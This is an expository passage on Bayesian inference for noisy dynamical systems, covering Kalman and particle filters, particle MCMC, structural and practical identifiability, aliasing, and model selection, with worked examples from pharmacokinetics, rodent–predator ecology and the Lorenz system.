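If the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, all these distributions are Gaussian, and the *Kalman filter* computes their means and variances exactly. In the example above with h = 0.01, the variance of the estimated position settles at 0.0176 after each reading. Suppose the estimate is 0.50. The forecast for the next position then has a mean of 0.495 and a variance of 0.0271. The forecast for the next reading has the same mean, but its variance is 0.0771 because it includes the measurement error. If the next reading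 is 0.80, its probability density under this forecast is 0.79, and the likelihood is multiplied by that number. The filter then moves its estimate 35% of the way from the forecast to the reading, to 0.60. An analyst who ignored measurement error would in effect move the estimate all the way to 0.80, which would require a kick three times the usual size.

With μₖ and Sₖ for the mean and variance of each forecast reading, the logarithm of the likelihood is

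ln p(Y | M) = −½ Σ [ (yₖ − μₖ)²/Sₖ + ln Sₖ + ln 2π ]

The first term penalises inaccurate forecasts. Galioto and Gorodetsky (2022), in *Likelihood-based generalization of Markov parameter estimation and multiple shooting objectives*, point out that the term ln Sₖ penalises uncertain ones and so discourages overfitting even without a prior on the coefficients.

This likelihood removes the bias in the example with little loss of precision. For a record of 100 time units sampled every 0.01, a large-sample calculation gives a spread of about 0.15 in the estimated rate, compared with 0.14 for perfect readings. The 0.15 figure holds even if the diffusion and the error variance are also unknown.

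The same three steps handle variables that the instrument doesn't measure. If a pendulum's angle is measured with a protractor and nothing else is measured, the filter still holds a joint distribution for the angle and the angular velocity. A faster pendulum will be further along at the next reading, so the two are correlated in the forecast. When the measured angle is further along than expected, the filter therefore raises its estimate of the velocity as well as the angle. The readings can't correct the estimate of a variable that influences nothing measurable. Even when a hidden variable does influence the readings, different choices of coordinates can fit them equally well, so Galioto and Gorodetsky fix the function that links state to reading before they sample the other coefficients.

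### Sampling the models

A filter computes the likelihood of one model, but finding the posterior requires the likelihoods of many. The usual approach is a *Markov chain Monte Carlo* method, which samples candidate models in proportion to their posterior probability. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the program proposes a small random change to the current model and computes the ratio of the new posterior density to the old. It accepts the change if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio. The difficult integral in the denominator of Bayes' theorem cancels out of the ratio, so the program doesn't need to compute it.

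The Kalman filter is no longer exact when the equations are nonlinear. A *particle filter* replaces its formulas with a set of guesses at the state, often hundreds or thousands. It moves each guess forward using the model's drift plus random noise, then weights it by how probable the next reading would be if that guess were correct. It then draws a new set of guesses from the old one in proportion to their weights. The average weight at each step estimates the probability of that step's reading, and the product of these averages estimates the likelihood. This estimate is random but unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is the true likelihood.

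Christophe Andrieu, Arnaud Doucet and Roman Holenstein combined the two methods in 2010 under the name *particle Markov chain Monte Carlo*. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) describes a version in which the program runs a particle filter for each proposed model and uses the estimated likelihood in the acceptance ratio as if it were exact. If the filter also stores the history of each guess, the program can output a possible hidden trajectory along with each model.

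One might expect the random errors in the likelihood to distort the posterior, but they don't. Let u stand for all the random numbers that the filter used, with density q(u), and let L̂(M, u) be the estimate they produced. The program is an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings sampler for the pair (M, u), with a target density proportional to

p(M) L̂(M, u) q(u)

Because the estimate L̂ is unbiased, averaging it over u gives the true likelihood. This leaves the prior times the likelihood, so once the chain has converged, the sampled models follow the exact posterior. This works only if the program keeps the estimate for the current model until it accepts a new model, as *MCMC for State Space models* (2025) emphasises. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) checks the result on a small problem whose likelihood has a formula. Over 20,000 iterations, the sampler with estimated likelihoods gave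 the same distribution as the sampler with exact ones.

A second version, *particle Gibbs*, alternately draws a whole trajectory given the current model and a new model given that trajectory. Drawing the model is the fully observed problem of the previous section, so that section's formulas apply directly when the time steps are short and the drift is linear in its coefficients.

The exactness holds only in the limit of a long run, which can take a lot of computation. If the filter greatly overestimates one model's likelihood, the chain may stay at that model for a long time. Vakili, Woonings and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Bayesian Estimator for Parameter Learning*, describe these methods as computationally demanding and poorly suited to systems with many variables. Their own estimator had a lower average error than particle Gibbs, though only for systems with known linear dynamics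 and an unknown output function. If the prior is right, no estimator has a smaller average squared error than the mean of the exact posterior, so particle Gibbs presumably did worse because it had not sampled the posterior well in the time allowed.

### The Kalman-filter version and least squares

Galioto and Gorodetsky give up exactness for speed by using the *unscented Kalman filter*, which represents the state by a Gaussian distribution at every step. For a state with d variables, it passes 2d + 1 chosen points through the nonlinear equations and fits a new Gaussian to the results. The computed likelihood has no random error, but the posterior is generally biased. The approximation should be worst when the state could be in either of two separate regions, such as the two sides of a double well, because a single Gaussian then has to cover both regions and the gap between them.

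Galioto and Gorodetsky compare this approach with two kinds of least squares, each of which leaves out one source of noise. One kind assumes that the system has no process noise, so it simulates a single path from the start and compares it with the whole record. In their example, an oscillator has a true frequency of 2. Over 10 seconds, the total squared error is 0.02 for a guess of 2.01 and 9.63 for a guess of 4. Over 1,000 seconds, the errors are 1,054 and 1,000, so the nearly correct guess scores worse than one that is wrong by a factor of two. This happens because the small error in frequency gradually puts the simulated path out of phase with the true one. Including process noise in the model prevents this, even if the real system has none, because the filter can correct its estimate of the state at every reading.

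The other kind assumes the readings are perfect and predicts each one from the one before. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics* (SINDy) is a popular example. It estimates rates of change from the data and fits them with as few terms as possible from a library of candidates. Galioto and Gorodetsky prove that a basic form of SINDy finds the peak of the Bayesian posterior when measurement noise is zero and the prior favours small coefficients.

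They tested both methods on a simulated van der Pol oscillator with 20 unknown drift coefficients. With 2,000 readings over 20 seconds and errors of 0.001, both recovered the motion, and SINDy was slightly closer. With 200 readings and errors of 0.25, the SINDy model settled to a standstill, while the Bayesian one kept oscillating much as the true system did. The second case is hard because, by a rough calculation, rates of change computed from readings 0.1 seconds apart with errors of 0.25 are wrong by about 3.5 units per second. SINDy smoothed the data first, but the readings were too sparse for that to work well.

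Galioto and Gorodetsky later simulated a damped pendulum under random pushes, measuring only its angle. They tried measurement intervals from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds and noise of up to 20% of the largest angle, with 100 simulated records for each combination. They compared their Bayesian method with one that estimated the response to a single push by least squares and built a model from that estimate. The Bayesian model's mean squared error was at least ten times smaller, both over the 20 seconds used for fitting and over the next 20, even though they discarded the worst of every 100 least-squares results and none of the Bayesian ones. The true system and the fitted model were both linear, so the test used the correct class of model.

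When the model class is wrong, fitted process noise can reflect the model's errors. Galioto and Gorodetsky fitted a linear model to a simulated pendulum whose swings were too wide for it to be accurate, using 24 readings with errors of 0.1. The posterior had two peaks, one for a good model with poor readings and one for a poor model with good readings. The second was much more probable and closer to the truth. The fitted process noise was large although the pendulum had none, because no other part of the model could absorb the errors in the drift. Strong process noise in a fitted model therefore doesn't show that the system itself is random. Averaging over two such peaks can also produce a bad forecast, and in one of their examples choosing the higher peak worked much better.

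### A predator that nobody counted

The populations of small rodents in northern Finland rise and fall over several years, and ecologists suspect that weasels and stoats drive the cycle. These predators are very hard to count. Smelyanskiy, Luchinsky and Millons (2018), in *Identification of nonlinear noisy dynamics of an ecosystem from observations*, tried to infer them from 80 rodent counts made at Kilpisjärvi between 1952 and 1992. In slightly adapted notation, with R for the density of rodents and P for that of the predators, their model is

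dR/dt = rR(1 − e₁ sin 2πt + ξ₁) − (r/K)R² − GR²/(R² + H₁²) − CRP/(R + H₂)

dP/dt = sP(1 − e₂ sin 2πt + ξ₂) − sQP²/R

The rodent population grows at a rate r that varies with the seasons and at random. Crowding, foxes and owls, and the unseen predators reduce it, in that order. The unseen predator population grows at a rate s until there is one such predator for every Q rodents.

The counts did not directly measure P, so nearly everything about its behaviour came from the second equation. The team assumed that one population of specialist predators matters, that its growth depends on the rodents in this particular way, and that the seasons and white noise affect it. They also assumed that foxes and owls take rodents according to a fixed rule and have no dynamics of their own. Ecologists had proposed these equations after long field studies, but Smelyanskiy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody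 knows the precise form of the predation or the predators' response. The inference estimated 13 unknown numbers and a trajectory within a structure the team had already chosen. To infer an unlogged part of an AI system in the same way, an investigator would need an equally good equation for that part.

Their method, unlike a filter, finds the single most probable trajectory for given coefficients, then updates the coefficients with formulas like those for a fully observed system. It repeats these two steps until the trajectory and coefficients agree. The posterior had many local peaks, so the team started the search from many points and weighted each peak by its probability.

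The estimated growth rate was 5.69 ± 0.49 a year, within the range of 4 to 7 quoted from ecologists. The carrying capacity K was 76 ± 17 rodents per hectare, below the quoted range of 100 to 300, and the number of rodents per predator was 43 ± 22. H₁ and H₂ describe how quickly predation levels off as rodents become plentiful. Their distributions were so flat that they gave almost no information about either value.

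A data set from Greenland allowed a check, since researchers there had counted both lemmings and stoats every year from 1988 to 2002. The team fitted the model twice, once with both sets of counts and once with the stoats left out. The sizes of the main coefficients, in scaled units, were:

| Coefficient | Both species | Lemmings only |
|---|---|---|
| Lemming growth | 2.24 | 4.53 |
| Lemming crowding | 4.07 | 7.26 |
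| Predation by stoats | 7.96 | 14.18 |
| Stoat growth | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Limit on stoats from lemming supply | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Without the stoat counts, growth, crowding and predation all came out about twice as large. Growth adds lemmings and the other two remove them, so increasing all three together probably leaves the net change much the same. The coefficients for the stoats changed less, by up to 30%. This is moderately encouraging, but the first column is also only an estimate, made by fitting 18 parameters to 30 counts, and the team reports that many other values fitted about as well. They also interpolated the yearly counts at steps of a thousandth of a year, which produced thousands of points without adding information.

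Smelyanskiy and colleagues point out that a long record can determine a system's equations of motion well and still leave its hidden state at any one time uncertain. This applies well beyond ecology. If the model is correct, the variance of each coefficient shrinks at least as fast as 1/T as the record length T grows, but noise sets a floor on the uncertainty about the hidden trajectory. The difference arises because every reading helps to determine the coefficients, while only the readings near a given moment help much with the state at that moment.

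### Training a network to do the inference

All these methods have to be run again for each new record. *Amortised inference* does most of the computation in advance. A program draws many models from the prior, simulates a record from each, and trains a neural network to infer the unknowns from the record. The trained network can then return an approximate posterior for a new record without a fresh search.

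Hänseroth, Wahlström and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Models for Amortized Bayesian System Identification*, do this with the kind of network that generates images. ("Diffusion" here means a way of producing samples, not the strength of a system's kicks.) During training, they add random noise to the true states and coefficients of a simulated record, and the network learns to estimate that noise with the help of the readings. To analyse a new record, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in 100 small steps. The result is one draw from the approximate posterior, and repeated draws show its spread. The same network can fill in missing readings. In one test, it filled a gap of 15 readings with a band that contained the true path.

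They used four simulated systems:

- a linear random walk with two unknown coefficients
- a noisy particle in a double well
- a linear system that responds to known inputs
- the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, without process noise.

They trained on records of 50 steps and measured how far the network's posterior was from a reference posterior. For the coefficients, the distance was two to five times that of particle Markov chain Monte Carlo, even after they increased the training data eightfold. However, the network was much faster. On the random walk, 1,000 independent samples took 7 seconds instead of 94 for a record of 50 steps, and 43 seconds instead of 760 for one of 250 steps. These times exclude training, so the saving matters mainly to someone with many records from the same kind of system.

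On the longer records the network estimated the states about as well as before for most of the systems, but its posterior for the coefficients didn't narrow. The exact posterior should narrow by a factor of about 2.2 when the record is five times as long. The network had learned to combine evidence only over stretches of up to 50 steps, so its error for the coefficients roughly doubled on the random walk and the double well. The analyst gets error bars that are too wide, which is at least a cautious mistake.

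The tests also assumed a lot. Hänseroth and colleagues knew the form of the equations and simulated the training data from them, so the network only had to find the coefficients and the states. The readings were noisy but covered every state variable, unlike in Finland, where the weasels were not counted at all. The network's posterior, like any other, covers only the candidate models, which here are the ones its simulator could produce.

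## When different models give the same data

The methods described so far can allow for noise, hidden variables and short records, but none of them can distinguish between two models that predict exactly the same data.

Suppose a patient swallows a dose D of a drug, and a clinic measures its concentration in the blood over the next day. A textbook model gives the concentration at time t as

y(t) = (F/V) × D × kₐ/(kₐ − kₑ) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

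where F is the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood, V is the volume it spreads through, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and elimination. F and V enter only through their ratio. If half as much of the drug arrives in half the volume, the concentration is the same at every moment, so blood samples can determine F/V but neither F nor V.

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) used this model to test software that works out whether an experiment can answer a given question. For 24 samples over 24 hours, the software reported that the data determined only three independent combinations of the four unknowns. Neither sampling four times as often nor sampling for 72 hours helped. Adding an injection into a vein did help, because all of an injected dose reaches the blood, so F is 1 by definition for that dose.

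### Structural and practical identifiability

A quantity is *structurally identifiable* if unlimited, noise-free data of the kind being collected would determine it. It is *practically identifiable* if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it well enough to be useful. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) recommends checking structural identifiability first, since an estimate means little without it. Process noise makes every path different, so *Exact identifiability analysis for a class of partially observed … models* (Browning, Chappell and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as equivalent when they give the measurements the same probability distribution. All these definitions assume the true model is among the candidates.

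Shetty and Braga-Neto's software calculates how much each predicted measurement would change if each parameter changed slightly. These results form a *sensitivity matrix* with one column for each parameter. If some combination of parameter changes leaves every prediction unchanged, the columns are linearly dependent, and the combination shows which parameters cannot be distinguished using the data. For the drug, that combination is an equal percentage change in F and V. If the columns are nearly dependent, the parameters are identifiable in principle but not in practice.

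In a plot of the posterior against F and V, the drug data produce a ridge along the line where F/V has the right value. More blood samples make the ridge thinner but no shorter. The likelihood is constant along the ridge, so the prior determines the relative probabilities of any two points on it. Any error bar on F alone therefore comes from the prior. A practical failure of identifiability can produce a similar ridge, but that ridge shortens as data accumulate, though perhaps too slowly to be useful.

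The posterior can also have several peaks. In the drug model, kₐ and kₑ can swap values if F/V changes to compensate. A drug with kₐ = 1.2, kₑ = 0.25, F = 0.6 and V = 30 gives the same curve as one with kₐ = 0.25, kₑ = 1.2, F = 0.6 and V = 6.25. The posterior mean of each rate could then be about 0.7, which fits the data badly. The sensitivity matrix cannot reveal the second solution because it describes only the effects of small parameter changes. The injection removes this ambiguity too, because an injected drug has no absorption phase and kₑ can be estimated directly from its decline.

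### Hidden variables can be relabelled

Engineers often describe a system with hidden variables by a pair of linear equations:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

yₜ = Cxₜ + zₜ

Here x is the hidden state, u a known input, y the measured output, w process noise and z measurement noise. The matrices A, B and C are unknown. Now describe the same state in different coordinates by writing x = Tx′, where T is any invertible matrix. The equations become

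x′ₜ₊₁ = (T⁻¹AT)x′ₜ + (T⁻¹B)uₜ + T⁻¹wₜ

yₜ = (CT)x′ₜ + zₜ

Replacing A, B and C with T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT leaves the output unchanged for every input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two models. Neural networks allow a more limited version of this substitution, since their hidden units can be reordered, along with their weights, without affecting the output.

The change can alter which variables appear to influence which. Suppose the system consists of two separate pools. Each receives the input, one keeps 90% of its contents from step to step and the other 50%, and the instrument measures their total. A single unit of input produces outputs of 2, 1.4, 1.06 and so on. The following matrices produce exactly the same outputs:

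A = [0, 1; −0.45, 1.4]  B = [0; 1]  C = [−1.4, 2]

where semicolons separate rows. In these coordinates, each variable's next value depends on the other variable, although the pools never exchange anything. Both descriptions do agree on the eigenvalues of A, which are 0.9 and 0.5, and on the response to any input.

The second description is in *canonical form*, a standard layout that contains exactly one description of each possible input–output behaviour. With one input, one output and d hidden variables, the original matrices have d² + 2d entries (120 when d = 10), while the canonical form has 2d free numbers (20 when d = 10).

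Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification*, compared the two layouts on simulated data. The posterior over the full matrices had several peaks and concentrated on a surface of equivalent models, while the posterior over the canonical parameters had a single peak and became Gaussian as the data grew. On 20 random systems with two hidden variables, sampling was more efficient with the canonical form than with the full matrices, by a factor that rose to nearly a thousand for longer records. In another test, the posterior mean of the full matrices fell between peaks and predicted an almost constant output, whereas the mean of the canonical parameters predicted the output well.

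The canonical form makes the calculation well behaved by fixing one set of coordinates. That choice is a convention, so it is no evidence that the system's physical parts correspond to those coordinates. Bryutkin and colleagues also assumed that the number of hidden variables was known. If the model has too many, the extra ones bring the ridges back.

Nonlinear equations usually permit fewer changes of coordinates, but they often still permit a change of scale. In the Finnish rodent model of the previous section, for example, doubling the number of unseen predators and halving both C and Q leaves the predicted rodent counts unchanged. Those counts therefore cannot determine Q, the number of rodents needed to support one predator. The scale of the estimate of 43 must come from something other than the counts, presumably the priors. Shetty and Braga-Neto describe the same symmetry in the standard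 predator–prey equations when only the prey are counted. It disappears if the initial number of predators is known, because that fixes the scale.

Sometimes the measurements are an unknown function of the state. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026) shows that the system's parameters can occasionally be identifiable even when this function is not.

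### Only a combination of parameters matters

Shetty and Braga-Neto also built a simulated world in which they could switch identifiability on and off. Two bodies move in a plane under a gravity-like attraction and a second, repulsive force

β s₁s₂ (1 − cos γr)/r²

where r is the distance between the bodies and s₁ and s₂ are hidden "charges". The charges also alter how strongly the pair resists sideways motion, again only through the product s₁s₂. Charges of 1 and 1 therefore produce exactly the same motion as charges of 2 and 0.5.

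Data from a single pair of bodies cannot even show that charges exist, because βs₁s₂ is one fixed number and could just as well be a constant of nature. If several pairs obey the same law but have different charges, the strength of the force varies from pair to pair, which no single constant can explain.

A team of language-model agents received the times, positions, velocities and masses, and tried to infer the law. The researchers scored how far the agents progressed through four discoveries: the inverse-square attraction, a short-range correction to it, the existence of a hidden property, and the form of the force that property produces. The agents made at least the first three discoveries in all eight runs with several pairs, but in one run of eight with another pair.

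This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents in the several-pair runs had instructions stating that the systems differed in an unobserved property of each body, which reveals much of the third discovery. They also had additional fitting tools. In a follow-up without the tools, the agents still passed the test for a hidden property in all eight runs, but found the right correction to the attraction in only two. With the tools and a single pair, they passed the test in one run and found the correction in eight. The follow-up separates the effect of the tools from that of the data, but not the effect of the instructions. The mathematics is stronger evidence because it shows, before any agent starts, what each set of data can determine.

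Even several pairs don't determine the individual charges, because doubling every charge and quartering the constants that multiply them leaves all the motion unchanged. A test on new data wouldn't expose a wrong choice either. Shetty and Braga-Neto show that any score based only on predictions for experiments of the same kind is the same for all such equivalent values. In two worlds of an existing physics benchmark, they found that the scoring favoured one explanation even though no permitted experiment could have distinguished it from its rivals. All 15 models that accurately predicted the trajectories in those worlds failed the explanation test, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem.

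Flexible models create a further version of the problem, even when every variable is measured. Loman and colleagues consider a substance that stimulates its own production at an unknown rate f(X) and decays at an unknown rate d:

dX/dt = f(X) − dX

If f can be any function, as when a neural network represents it, then raising d by 1 and adding X to f leaves the total rate of change the same. The data determine that total but not how it divides into production and decay. The fitted value of d would therefore be arbitrary, even if an investigator chose the equation because it contains a decay term.

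### Sampling is too slow

Consider two variables that circle around zero while friction pulls them in:

dx₁/dt = −αx₁ − ωx₂ + ξ₁

dx₂/dt = ωx₁ − αx₂ + ξ₂

The kicks ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent and have the same strength D. Between readings a time h apart, the expected position rotates by ωh radians and shrinks by a factor of e^(−αh). The accumulated kicks spread the position equally in all directions, with a variance of D(1 − e^(−2αh))/(2α), which doesn't depend on ω. The record therefore depends on ω only through the rotation between readings.

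If h = 1, then ω = 1 and ω = 1 + 2π give the same probability to every record, because the faster system makes one extra full turn between readings. With a flat prior, the posterior has equally high peaks at 1, 1 + 2π, 1 + 4π and so on, and also at 1 − 2π, which is a rotation in the opposite direction. More readings at unit intervals make each peak narrower but don't remove any. Readings at half-unit intervals separate the first two, because the systems then turn by 0.5 and 0.5 + π between readings and end up pointing in opposite directions.

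This effect is called *aliasing*. Linear systems avoid it if no rotation completes half a turn between readings (Bhandari, 2026, *Measuring the Arrow of Time*). Sampling speed therefore matters more here than it did for the precision of the drift, because readings taken too far apart can leave the drift ambiguous however many are collected.

This example is a worst case because its kicks are equally strong in both directions. Mlikota (2026) recounts the history of the problem in *Parameter Identification and Inference in Discretely Sampled or Temporally Aggregated Autoregressions*. In 1973 Phillips concluded that infinitely many continuous-time models could match the same evenly spaced data. Ten years later Hansen and Sargent showed that the number is finite, because most of the alternatives would need kicks with a negative variance. Their argument rules out none of the alternatives when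 the kicks are equal, since each alternative rotation rate then works with the same diffusion.

Unequal kicks can remove this ambiguity. Suppose α = 0.5, ω = 1 and the kicks to one variable have three times the variance of those to the other. Each alternative value of ω would need a different diffusion matrix to match the data, and a short calculation shows that all of these matrices have a negative variance in some direction, which is impossible. This leaves ω = 1 as the only possible value, even with readings at unit intervals. Fast rotation would make the cloud of positions nearly circular even when the kicks are unequal, so an elongated cloud is evidence that the rotation is slow.

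Uneven sampling is another remedy. *The Continuous Latent Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Dynamics Framework* (2026) proves that a linear drift can be identified from how the expected state changes over two intervals, if the ratio of their lengths is irrational. For the rotating pair, intervals of 1 and √2 would work, because no additional rotation makes a whole number of turns in both. The problem doesn't arise in every system. *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that evenly spaced readings at any interval can identify a noise-free linear system if the eigenvalues of its matrix are real and distinct, which means nothing in it rotates.

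Systems that move in discrete steps have a similar ambiguity. Suppose one system multiplies its previous value by 0.9 at each step and another multiplies it by −0.9, both with added noise. The first drifts slowly and the second tends to change sign at every step, but recording every second value gives a factor of 0.81 for both. Mlikota shows that recording the sum of each pair of values, instead of only the second, removes the ambiguity.

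### When noise reveals what averages hide

Noise can also help with hidden variables. Take a pair of variables of which only x is measured:

dx/dt = −ax + by

dy/dt = cx − dy

Differentiating the first equation and eliminating y gives

d²x/dt² + (a + d) dx/dt + (ad − bc)x = 0

As Loman and colleagues point out, the record of x can therefore determine a + d and ad − bc, but none of the four coefficients separately. For example, a = 2, d = 1 and bc = 1 give the same equation for x as a = d = 1.5 and bc = 1.25.

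Browning and colleagues analysed this system under random kicks. If the kicks act only on x, and the analyst knows this, then a, d and the product bc all become identifiable. An experimenter can also make them identifiable by setting x to a chosen value without changing y. The average of x then begins to return at rate a, before y has had time to respond. Random kicks to x alone are in effect many small experiments of this kind.

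If the kicks may act on both variables, much of this advantage disappears. The full model, including the noise and the resting point of each variable, has nine unknowns, and the undisturbed record determines only five combinations of them, leaving four undetermined. Three of these four arise because y can be redefined by rescaling it, shifting it or mixing in some of x. The fourth is a real ambiguity about the noise in y, and choosing canonical coordinates would not remove it.

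A chemical example shows more clearly what noise contributes. Pairs of X molecules combine into Y, and each Y can split back into two X. Both kinds of molecule also enter and leave the system, so there are six reaction rates, and only the amount of X is measured. In a large volume, where random fluctuations average out, the data determine only five combinations of the six rates, and the rate at which X enters can't be separated from the rate at which Y enters.

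Suppose each Y splits at a rate of 1 and leaves at a rate of 1. Reduce the supply of X by two molecules per unit time and increase the supply of Y by two. If there is now always one more Y than before, its splitting replaces the two missing X, so the average amount of X stays the same as before, but its fluctuations change. Molecules of X that arrive one at a time, at a rate of two per unit time, add 2 to the variance of X per unit time, while the same number arriving in pairs adds 4.

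Browning and colleagues found that this additional information makes all six rates at least locally identifiable, meaning that no other set of rates close to the true one gives the same data. The noise adds no new unknowns because the reactions cause it.

The result is structural, and Browning and colleagues warn that a parameter may still be impossible to estimate in practice if it depends on fine details of the fluctuations. Measurement noise would make estimation harder, since it adds fluctuations of its own. The method applies mainly to systems with one measured and one hidden variable, where the hidden variable enters the equations in a simple way. Browning and colleagues do not expect it to extend well to several hidden variables.

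### Inputs that never vary and states that never occur

Data can also fail to identify a system if too little changes during the recording. Suppose the two pools described earlier receive a constant input. Once they have settled, the slow pool holds 10 times the input and the fast one holds twice the input, so their total is 12 times the input. Pools that keep 80% and about 86% of their contents would settle at the same total. However long the record, the settled total provides only one number, but the system has four unknowns.

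Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero. A constant input is exciting only of order 1, since the difference between two successive values is always zero. A sine wave is exciting of order 2. The settled response to it provides only two numbers, the size of the output and its delay, so identifying the pools takes an input with several frequencies.

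In a system without inputs, whether the data can identify the model depends instead on the starting state. If one of two separate pools begins empty and nothing disturbs it, the record contains no information about how fast it drains. Wang and colleagues require a starting state that sets off every independent part of the motion. In a stochastic system, process noise can also do this.

Unvisited states are a more serious problem in nonlinear systems, because behaviour in one region may be a poor guide to behaviour in another. Many systems have several stable regimes, and the starting points that lead to a regime form its *basin*. Göring, Hess and colleagues studied this in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024), using the Duffing system, which behaves like a ball that rolls with friction and settles in one of two valleys. They trained three kinds of flexible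 model, 50 times each, on four paths from one valley. The models reproduced those paths but failed in the other valley. More data from the first valley did not help, but data from both valleys quickly did.

The models could represent both valleys. When Göring and colleagues took networks that had already learned the whole system and trained them further on one valley, the error there hardly changed, but the error in the other valley rose about twentyfold. They also prove that for sufficiently flexible models, infinitely many fits are perfect in the observed valleys and wrong elsewhere. A Bayesian analysis with such a model should remain as uncertain about the unseen valley as the prior was, but a single trained network gives one prediction there and no indication that the data didn't inform it.

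These simulations had no process noise. Noise would eventually knock the ball over the hill, so a long enough record would contain both valleys. But the typical wait grows exponentially as the noise weakens, so a second regime that is identifiable in principle may never appear in a real record.

Knowing the form of the equations can make up for the missing data. SINDy, which fits rates of change with a few terms from a library, recovered both valleys from paths in one of them when its library contained the right terms. Göring and colleagues prove that a single path is generally enough in this case, as long as it doesn't satisfy an algebraic equation that the library can express. For example, a path that stays on the circle x² + y² = 1 isn't enough, because adding a multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the equations changes the motion everywhere except on the circle.

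When the researchers removed from SINDy's library the cubic term that the Duffing equations need, the resulting equations were at best accurate near the observed path. The successful fit's predictions for the unseen valley depended on both the data and the library, and the data from the first valley could not show that the library was right for the second.

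## Choosing a model when none may be true

An analyst who doesn't know which terms belong in the equations can treat the form of the equations as another unknown and give each candidate form a probability.

### The marginal likelihood and its approximations

Write F for a form, such as a particular list of terms in the drift, and c for its coefficients. The probability of the record Y under F is an average over all the values that the coefficients might have:

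p(Y | F) = ∫ p(Y | c, F) p(c | F) dc

This is the *marginal likelihood*, or evidence. It penalises flexibility without any extra rule, because a form with more coefficients spreads its prior probability over more possibilities, most of which fit badly. Suppose an analyst adds a term whose coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and the record narrows it to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average likelihood is about 1/800 of the peak, so the new term must raise the peak likelihood more than 800-fold before the evidence favours it. A prior range of −100 to 100 would raise that threshold to 8,000-fold but hardly change the estimate of the coefficient. Comparisons between forms are therefore much more sensitive to the prior than estimates within one form.

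The integral is often hard to compute. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) replaces it with

ln p(Y | F) ≈ ln L − (n/2) ln N

where L is the highest likelihood that the form can reach, n the number of coefficients and N the number of data points. With 10,000 points, each coefficient has to raise the log-likelihood by 4.6. For the drift of a noisy system, Gerardos and Ronceray (2025), in *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, put the duration of the record in place of N, since faster sampling adds almost no information about the drift.

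The older Akaike criterion penalizes each coefficient by only 1. Gerardos and Ronceray show that it accepts any given useless term about 16% of the time, however long the record. With ten independent useless terms in the library, it would accept at least one about 82% of the time. BIC avoids this as the record grows, but its penalty doesn't depend on the number of candidate terms. Gerardos and Ronceray propose a penalty of ln(n₀/p) per term, where n₀ is the size of the library and p is the tolerated chance of a false inclusion. For 30 terms and p = 0.001, the penalty is 10.3. In four simulated systems, their criterion found exactly the right terms in nearly every run once the record was long enough.

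Another approach is to choose a prior that pushes coefficients towards zero. Niven, Cordier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamical System Identification, Model Selection and Model Uncertainty Quantification by Bayesian Inference* that a Gaussian prior adds a penalty proportional to c² to the squared error, while a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, adds one proportional to |c|. The Gaussian penalty is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks useless coefficients without removing them. The Laplace penalty is as steep near zero as anywhere else, so the most probable value of a weakly supported coefficient is exactly zero.

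When Niven and colleagues tested the methods on the Lorenz system, the Laplace version (known as LASSO) made errors of about 0.001 in the coefficients, and SINDy's errors were smaller than a trillionth. These results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on noisy data, because the researchers calculated the rates of change by putting the noisy states into the true equations, so the relation the methods had to find was exact.

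### A search for the structure of coupled systems

A library of 30 terms allows about a billion forms. In *Parameter and Structure Inference for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, Morris, Smelyanskiy and Millonas used BIC with a *beam search*, which examines only a small part of these forms. The program represents each form as a row of on/off switches, one per term, and starts with 16 forms. It flips the first switch in each, scores the 32 old and new forms, keeps the best 16 and moves on to the next switch. It computes every score with the fast algorithm for fully observed systems described earlier.

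They ran the search on 100 simulated records of the Lorenz system, each with 5,000 points and very weak noise. It found every correct term in every run, except the damping of x₃, which it found in 94. But it also added the same wrong term to the equation for x₃ every time, with a coefficient of about −0.04, so no run recovered exactly the right structure. Chance would not produce the same mistake 100 times. More likely, the extra term partly corrected a small bias in the likelihood, which may have come from treating each time step as a straight line. A heavier penalty might have removed the term in these records, but a bias of this kind would outweigh any fixed penalty if the record were long enough.

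The full library for three Lorenz systems coupled in a ring has 495 terms, too many to search. Morris and colleagues assumed that the equations inside each system were known and searched only the 54 possible coupling terms.

The last test had three predators, each with a main prey, and some weak links to other prey. Across ten simulated data sets, the search always found the main prey of the second and third predators. It found the weak link to another prey species in only 3 of the ten for one of these predators and in 7 for the other. A missing term in the chosen model was therefore poor evidence that the link did not exist.

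### What the posterior does when every candidate is wrong

The correct equations were among the candidates in all of these searches. A set of candidates that leaves them out is *misspecified*.

When none of the candidate models is true, the posterior's behaviour depends on each candidate's *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, which is the average amount by which the truth's log-likelihood exceeds the candidate's. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that under fairly general conditions the posterior narrows around the candidate with the smallest divergence, however large that divergence is. Their proof that the posterior approaches a Gaussian there is mainly for independent observations. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, shows similar convergence for time series,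 using the divergence per unit of time.

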